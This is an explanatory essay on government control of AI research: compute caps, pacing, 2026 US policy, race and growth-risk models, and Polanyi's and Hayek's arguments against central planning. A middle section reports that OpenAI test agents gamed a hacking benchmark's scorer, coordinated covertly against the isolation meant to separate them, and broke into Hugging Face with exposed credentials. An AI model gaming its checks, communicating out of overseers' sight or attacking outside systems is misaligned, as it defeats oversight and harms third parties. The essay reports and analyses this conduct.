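# Should governments centrally direct AI research, set its goals or limit compute?

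## What would it mean for a government to direct AI research or limit compute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research means designing and building computer systems that can do what people do by thinking, such as writing software, proving theorems or holding a conversation. A handful of companies do most of the leading research. A company or institute that trains the most capable models of its time is called a frontier developer, and the clearest examples at the end of 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their managers decide what to research, how many computers to buy for it and when to release the results.

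A government could take over some of those decisions by running or owning the research, setting its goals, or limiting its inputs. People arguing about "government control of AI" often treat these as one policy, but someone can consistently support one and oppose the others.

### Owning, steering and limiting

A government that runs or owns AI research employs the researchers, or controls the companies that do, and decides who works on what. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme for AI. A centralised project is a single state-run or state-backed effort that replaces the competing developers of a country or alliance.

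Setting goals is a milder intervention. Laboratories remain private or academic, and officials steer them with grants, contracts, data and access to public equipment. President Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025 is an example. It brings together 15 federal agencies, industry, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories to apply AI to scientific problems, according to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Participating companies remain free to build whatever else they like.

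A government can also limit the inputs to AI research without taking ownership of it or setting its goals. The most important input here is compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. A compute cap is a legal limit on how much compute a training run, a developer or a whole country may use. It would apply to a company even if no official had ever read the company's research plans. A centralised project, by contrast, might use more compute than any company does now.

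### What compute is, and why it attracts regulators

The unit for counting compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication by a computer. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures the run's size. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.)

Training is the process that turns an empty model into a useful one. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, which start out random. During training the computer takes in text in small pieces, or tokens, compares the model's guess at the next token with the real one, and nudges the parameters so as to shrink the error. For each token this costs roughly six operations per parameter: two to make the guess and four to work out the correction. A run with N parameters and D tokens therefore takes about

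C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, gets through perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a run like this, so one chip would need some three thousand years. Sixteen thousand of them need about ten weeks.

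Running a finished model takes less compute than training it, about two operations per parameter per token, because the computer only has to guess the next token. One answer takes little compute, but a popular model produces a great many. By the same arithmetic, the total compute used to run a model overtakes the compute used to train it once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as it learned from.

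Research experiments use compute too. Before committing to a large run, a developer's researchers train many smaller models to test changes in the design, the data or the training method, and they discard most of the changes. Customers never see this compute, but it produces better methods. Research has become harder to separate from ordinary use now that AI systems do some of it. An AI agent that writes training code for its own developer uses chips in the same way as an agent that writes accounting software for a client. This makes it harder to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, without also taking computing power from customers.

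Chips appeal to regulators because they are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Researchers can take ideas to a new employer and thieves can copy datasets, but a chip can only be in one place at a time. Frontier training needs many thousands of chips, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. The supply chain is also narrow, which gives inspectors a place to start counting. Nvidia designs the largest share of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines that TSMC uses.

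The count leaves out algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. After two years, a developer that stayed under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP could build a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. In that case, a fixed cap on compute would allow steadily more capable models. How quickly the achievable capability rose would depend partly on whether the cap also slowed the experiments that produce new methods.

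### From disclosure rules to state ownership

Most government policies on AI, and most proposals from AI governance scholars, fall between full central control and none. The table orders the options by how much control they give the state over a company's decision to build and release a model.

| Degree of intervention | What the government does | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Invites promises and sets no penalty for breaking them | Everything |
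| Disclosure | Makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents | What to build and when to release it |
| Licensing | Approves or refuses a model before training or release | What to propose for approval |
| Pacing | Slows the growth of AI capabilities without halting it | What to build within the speed limit |
| Pause | Halts the development of more capable AI, for a set time or until a condition is met | How to use and sell existing models |
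| State ownership | Does the research itself | Little or nothing |

California, New York and Illinois already require disclosure, through laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's law, SB 53, is a year old, and Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how the state implements it will affect AI governance well beyond California. The stricter measures are only proposals in Congress. A pending Senate bill would set up licensing, and a House discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would allow pacing, under which a federal agency could limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models".

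Compute can be the measure used at several of these levels, which causes some confusion. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies. If the duty is to file a safety plan, the threshold is part of a disclosure regime and does not limit compute. If training above the threshold is banned, the threshold is a compute cap. Raising the cap on a schedule would pace the industry, while freezing it low enough would amount to a pause on larger runs.

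The rows are ordered by who decides, which is a poor guide to how fast AI would advance. A state that owned its laboratories could push them harder than any company would dare, while a pause would stop the most advanced work but leave every firm in private hands. Choosing research goals has no row of its own because officials can do it through anything from a grant programme to a direct order.

### Who decides today

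In the United States, companies make these decisions, under closer federal attention than a year ago. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that provides for federal access to advanced models a month before their release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the arrangement as a voluntary collaboration with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the earlier text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to endanger "that lead".

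On 29 September, the White House and six companies announced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", or White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls", and reads it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The companies also agreed to give their boards a role in overseeing safety, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At the launch, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

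The accord's name can be misread. On the day of the launch, Trump also signed an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. "SI" in a federal document therefore means AI of any strength, while researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

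Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It has four members under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). Trump's announcement gave it the job of coordinating the government's dealings with technology companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and public-interest groups (The News International, *‘Super Intelligence Force’*, 2026), which is far from the role of a licensing authority. On 3 December its chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026, quoting Semafor). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.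 The deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

It is less clear whether the US government already approves model releases. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Senate's licensing bill would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If they are right, frontier developers already wait for federal approval. The terms that journalists have reported are weaker, since neither a month's early access nor a nonbinding accord is a permit. Officials may well have more influence in practice than these terms give them, because a company that has shown them a model and heard their objections would think hard before releasing it anyway, particularly if it sells to the government. But Hashim and colleagues make the remark in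 passing and give no example with it. On this evidence, the United States has voluntary review before release, and calling that licensing would be a stretch.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's permission to release the model, but the Commission can restrict or recall it afterwards.

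Britain has no general AI statute. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release where the developers agree to it.

China comes closest to licensing. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, whose concerns include political content. The rule covers only services offered to the public, so a company can train a model or use one internally without the assessment or filing.

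None of the four caps the compute that its own companies may use for training. The United States comes closest, having restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, more tightly in some years than in others.

In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast. People who agree on this could still disagree about caps, licences or state laboratories. Hashim and colleagues report a result closer to a policy question: voters polled by the newsletter Transformer wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

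### The main positions

Supporters of a state project think AI is too important to national power to leave to private firms, or that merging the competitors would end a dangerous race between them. The case for such a project depends largely on whether a government could run the research well and whether anyone should trust a single institution with the resulting AI.

Advocates of an international halt think a national project would pose the same danger as a private one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They therefore want states to agree to stop developing it and to enforce the agreement on each other, and they see little use in a limit that applies in only one country.

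Those who favour domestic pacing accept that more capable AI is coming and want time for safety research and for institutions to adjust. Their case depends on how large a lead the country has, how quickly rivals would close it, and whether a limit can slow the dangerous work.

The broadest camp favours ordinary regulation. Its members want testing, incident reports, liability for harm and perhaps licences, and most would let companies decide how fast to do research. Some see speed as an advantage to protect. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, for example, argued in a Transformer essay for safeguards that still let America move fast.

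Defenders of minimal intervention doubt that officials know enough to do better than the firms, and fear that delay would let China take the lead. According to the federal website, whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". If so, every month of review lowers the chance that the United States will set them. Londono (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the September accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but added that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

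## Why slow AI down at all, and what would delay cost?

The case for slowing AI down starts with competition between the companies that build it. A company that releases a stronger model first wins customers and investors and keeps most of that gain, but if its hurry makes a disaster more likely, other people bear nearly all of the expected harm. Suppose a developer earns an extra $10 billion by launching early, and its haste adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The expected loss is $100 billion, ten times the gain, but the company bears almost none of it. Economists call such a cost an externality, a standard reason for governments to intervene in markets.

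Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a further problem for managers who do worry about catastrophe. Everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but a developer that slows down alone may only let a rival take its place.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a small mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

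A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. This means a team does not care who wins when e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1. When µ is large, differences in skill matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners.

Take the case where no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that event it now runs ε more risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the two effects balance:

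ε × s × e / µ = ε / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If µ is at least e × n, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n). With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams run no risk of disaster, while five teams settle at a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

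| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Risk rises when teams know how capable they or their rivals are, because they can then judge when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking chances. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader reduces its safety precautions just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, which in a close race means abandoning nearly all of them.

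Adding teams can lower the risk. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

These percentages depend on strong assumptions and are not forecasts. The first assumption is that the race has one finish and one winner, whereas AI companies in 2026 sell competing models at the same time and the runner-up still earns a lot. The second is that every precaution slows a team down, although a developer whose customers refuse to buy unreliable agents might gain from safety work. The third is that the teams cannot make binding agreements. Relaxing any of these assumptions can greatly reduce the risk.

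Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, build trust and agree to hold back. The last remedy is in tension with the finding about information, because rivals who want to check that everyone is holding back have to learn a good deal about each other's progress. Without an agreement, that transparency could make a close race worse.

### What changed in 2026

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but none did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks the idea "made little sense back then". He argues that researchers would have had little to study in the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He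 compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

That is a fair point about technical research, but governments also need time, and they could have used it in 2023. The AI workers who called for pacing AI development in 2026 complained that the world still lacked the tools to do it.

Earlier in 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He soon changed his mind, and he gives two reasons.

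One reason to slow down is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, Axios reported, and Amodei made a similar statement about the major AI companies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The share of code is a weak measure of research speed, since researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them. By September Amodei had gone further, claiming that progress had become "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If that continues, a safety team that needs a fixed number of months to understand a model will fall further behind with each release.

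The other reason is an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give this account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

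On 8 July OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and capture a secret string. OpenAI had accidentally given some of the agents impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages. They turned the store into a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

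Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and reject flags obtained the wrong way, so they tried to fool the scorer. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn from the result.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day the same agent found a way to extract data by uploading a malicious dataset, and hundreds of others copied the method. By that afternoon one agent was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part. More than 90% of those active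 on the board at that stage joined quickly, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

Early reports, including Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), described an attempt to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and whenever agents reasoned about falsifying their records, they aimed to trick the scorer, not people. This looks more like cheating in an exam than rebellion. It is still alarming because the agents carried out a coordinated attack on an outside company without being given a hostile goal.

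OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account of the investigation, although the investigators reported that, apart from the cuts they flagged, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' intentions.

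It is less obvious that the incident justifies slowing the whole industry, since OpenAI could repair its faulty tasks and isolate its agents better without anyone else changing speed. Amodei answers that the damage stayed small because the agents were not yet very capable. He worries that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast holds only if the agents' skills grow faster than the defences. It is easier to defend the narrower lesson that a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered one of the models involved. Nolan reports that this model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

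The incident also gave weight to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that 1,224 employees of frontier developers published on 28 July. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Many signatories were senior, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but they were a small minority of staff. They made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to a count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi that reprints the letter.

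Soares thought the letter far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge's chance of collapsing would close it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected from the other side, arguing that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". He was surprised to find the discussion "so filled with doom", according to Semafor.

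Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee had resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives", as Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. He does not want training or technical progress to stop. He wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. The plan has three parts:

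1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

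Two competitors agreed within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also allow embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, replied, "Dario is right." *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports both responses.

The companies' actions are more informative than their leaders' posts. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some work on models after finding that its forthcoming Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on. In September Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing, according to *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026). A pure race model does not predict that a leading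 team will stop on its own. But Fortune (2026) reported that while OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training to investigate incidents, both were also said to be working on more powerful models. Such partial pauses are roughly what one would expect of companies that fear both a disaster and their competitors.

### Should the companies set the pace?

If AI companies now want to slow down, the government may not need to make them. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that relying on such assurances is a mistake. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but Anthropic was leading the race and preparing its own stock market listing when Amodei wrote his plan. Karpf argues that every part of the plan would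 benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise any part that got in its way.

Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the law requires bank supervision and backs it with large fines. He argues that an evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices for a fraction of an Anthropic salary will sooner or later apply for a job there. He expects the arrangement to resemble Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than bank supervision after 2008.

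Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Karpf also overstates his case by calling the plan self-regulation, since Amodei asks governments to require the first step of every frontier developer and says that parts of the second need government support. Still, the Hugging Face investigation supports part of the criticism. The investigators worked on terms that OpenAI had agreed to, and OpenAI could redact. A regulator with legal powers would not have needed to negotiate over terms or redactions.

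Karpf's complaint is about who decides, and someone who shares it might want the state to slow AI down more than Amodei wants it to. The complaint does not settle how much slowing would be worthwhile.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Delay has costs of its own. If AI raises incomes and cures diseases, then people who wait for it stay poorer and some of them die. (Investors would lose as well, and Axios links about 40% of the stock market to expectations about AI, but a fall in share prices is not the same thing as a loss to society.)

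Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, set the gains from growth against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of his model, society uses AI for T years and then stops. While AI runs, income per person grows at a rate g and everyone faces a yearly probability δ of extinction. One more year of AI brings extra income worth g × c × u′(c), where c is current income, u(c) is the wellbeing it provides and u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more dollar. The same year puts all of u(c) at risk with probability δ. Society should stop when the two are equal:

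u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar adds less to their well-being.

How quickly it rises depends on a number economists call γ, which describes how fast the value of extra income falls. At γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If AI makes income grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best policy is:

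| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Income at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

So a society with γ = 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while a society with γ = 2 should stop within five years. Both values are within the range economists commonly use, which is 1 to 3.

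Even if AI could deliver unlimited income immediately, at a one-off risk, how much risk to accept would still depend on γ. With γ = 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, so almost any risk is acceptable. With γ = 2, wellbeing can rise only from 6 to 7 on Jones's scale, so society should accept a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. The range in Soares's remark runs from below that limit to far above it.

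The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so society should never start, whatever the value of γ. But Jones finds that people with a high γ will accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because the gain and the possible loss are then both years of life. A technology that doubled everyone's remaining years, without making any of them better, would justify a one-off risk of up to 50% for someone who counts all those years equally.

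The main weakness of the simple model for a debate about slowing down is that it assumes the yearly risk never changes. A society in the model can choose how much AI to have, but it cannot get safer AI by waiting.

### The value of waiting for evidence

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast different sectors of an economy should adopt a new technology that raises their productivity but may cause a disaster. In their model, nobody knows at the start whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster comes at random, at a rate of λ a year, and some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one.

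Each quiet year is evidence of safety. If µ₀ is the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, then after t years without a disaster the probability is

µ(t) = µ₀e^(−λt) / (µ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − µ₀)

With µ₀ = 20% and λ = 10%, µ(t) falls to about 8% after ten years without a disaster. In a simplified version of the model, a sector should adopt the technology once its yearly gain exceeds µ(t) × λ × D, where D is the lasting damage a disaster would do there. At the start, only sectors where that damage would be less than 50 times the yearly gain should adopt. After ten years without a disaster, the limit is about 119 times. A sector where the damage would be 80 times the yearly gain should wait between five and six years.

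Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly and then accelerate. They also find that if the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Companies left to themselves adopt too early because they do not pay for all the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but usually cannot fully correct this.

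The conclusion depends on irreversibility. If every user could switch back at once and suffer no lasting harm, society could adopt the technology everywhere and drop it at the first sign of trouble. The conclusion also depends on how society learns about faults. In the model, evidence accumulates as time passes, but engineers discover many faults only when people use a product, so in those cases a slow rollout also slows learning. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI learned how its agents behave in large groups by running them in large groups.

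The model also concerns adoption, not research. It gives a reason to keep AI out of power grids for some years while developers continue training better models. To apply it to training, one must also assume that a model can do irreversible harm before anyone adopts it. That assumption seemed far-fetched when Acemoglu and Lensman wrote, but seems less so after July 2026.

### The people who die in the meantime

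In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the race model, makes the strongest case against a long delay. He compares AI companies to a patient considering risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, rather than to people playing Russian roulette, as their critics often do. He chooses this comparison because everyone now alive is going to die, and about 170,000 people die every day.

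He counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Suppose that superintelligence, if it goes well, reduces the risk of death at every age to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it increases expected years of life whenever

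(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97%. Even someone as pessimistic as the gloomier experts in Soares's remark could favour going ahead on this calculation, if the alternative were never to build it.

But few people propose never building advanced AI, and whether to build it now or later depends on how quickly the danger falls. About 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the population. For people now alive, a year's delay therefore breaks even if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 0.75% of its current value. If that chance is 80%, the year has to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.4%. The required reduction grows as the present population ages. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life, the risk would have to fall from 20% to 18%. Even Bostrom's way of counting favours waiting if safety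 research can reduce the risk by more than that, but if the research is making no progress, each year of waiting loses tens of millions of lives and gains nothing.

Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to very capable AI, then pausing briefly before putting it into full use, when researchers can study the real system. Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 and wants a slower pace now for a similar reason. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and one fear is that it would only lead to a larger jump in capabilities later.

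His conclusion depends most on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that measure, the deaths during a few decades of delay count for very little. The conclusion also depends on the 1,400 years, because if superintelligence only doubled the remaining 40 years, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 50%.

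Much of the medical benefit might also arrive without superintelligence. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his version of pacing would let companies keep improving and selling models. The 62 million deaths a year are therefore an upper limit on the annual deaths from delay. The actual number would include only deaths that faster AI would have prevented and slower AI would not, and nobody has estimated it with any confidence.

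Nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the risk either, and advocates of slowing AI disagree widely about it. Amodei thinks that one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. By Bostrom's method, Amodei's two years would be worthwhile if they reduced a 20% risk to about 19%. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it to about 14% even if the annual death rate stayed at 0.75%, and lower still if the death rate rose as the present population aged.

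## Can a central authority know what researchers should work on?

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on what researchers learn in the extra time. A government that wanted them to learn more about safety would have to favour some kinds of research over others, and critics of planning have long argued that no central authority can make that choice well. British scientists debated the question in the 1930s and 1940s, when many of them admired the Soviet Union for planning its science.

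### Bernal's plan and Polanyi's puzzle

The best-known advocate of planning was J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) blamed hunger and most disease on outdated political and economic systems, since the technical means to end them already existed. He thought a well-funded scientific drive could also remove evils that seemed incurable. A year later he published a book with the same title, and The Spectator (1939) cited its passage on hunger, overwork and disease as representative.

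According to The Spectator (1949), Bernal held that modern research could be free and efficient only with a degree of central, democratic planning. But he did not want officials to assign experiments. He described science as a willing collaboration in which "Not orders, but advice, determine action", and he expected it to produce radical changes that nobody could predict. *Red information scientist*, a study of Bernal's archive, notes that his 1939 book also contained a blueprint for reforming how British scientists share their results. That reform would have helped scientists coordinate even without a planner.

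Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the classic reply in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He asks how a group of helpers could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. They could divide the pieces equally and each work alone. That would work well for shelling peas, but few of the pieces in any one pile would fit together. Polanyi gives no numbers, but a puzzle of 25 by 40 pieces has 1,935 joins, and ten helpers with random piles could make only about 190 of them. If each helper gets a complete copy of the puzzle instead, the group does little better than its best member, because everyone repeats the same work.

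Polanyi's solution is to let everyone work on one puzzle in full view of the others. Whenever someone fits a piece, the rest look for the next step it makes possible. Each helper can watch one stretch of the edge and a few loose pieces, so someone usually spots an opening sooner than any one person would. If the group instead appoints a director and waits for instructions, it can use only the openings the director notices.

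Polanyi compares science to a jigsaw puzzle that people assemble together, with published results showing each scientist what the others have done. Nobody has seen the finished picture, so he wants each step to be taken by the person most competent to judge it. He concludes that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill".

Polanyi supports this with a story from January 1945, when he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme and could not think of one technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity, by then forty years old. Within months, the atomic bomb provided one. If two learned men could not foresee this use in 1945, no planner in 1905 could have paid Einstein to work towards it. But the story also supports the case for planning. Polanyi and Russell did not know of the use partly because the work was secret, and a government project was already building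 the bomb. A government could plan the bomb once physicists had discovered nuclear fission, even though nobody could have planned the discovery of relativity for the sake of a weapon.

Polanyi's other example is closer to what an AI ministry might attempt. In 1945 the committee that financed British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to write the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. The physicist who proposed the exercise also called the reports "rather disappointing". The Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, but this had almost no effect on the universities. Polanyi treats the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve on spontaneous growth, but it is one failed survey, described by an opponent of central planning, and the universities were free to ignore the recommendations.

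In Polanyi's republic of science, scientists control one another through journals, appointments and grants, and he admits that they sometimes suppress original work. He does not object to government money if scientific opinion determines where it goes. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

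### From prices to research results

The economist Friedrich Hayek had already made a similar argument about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which vessel is sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics cannot capture this knowledge, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in ways that matter. He concluded that decisions should be left to "the man on the spot".

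That person still has to coordinate with everyone else, and prices make this possible. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users all over the world economise, though hardly any of them need to know what happened.

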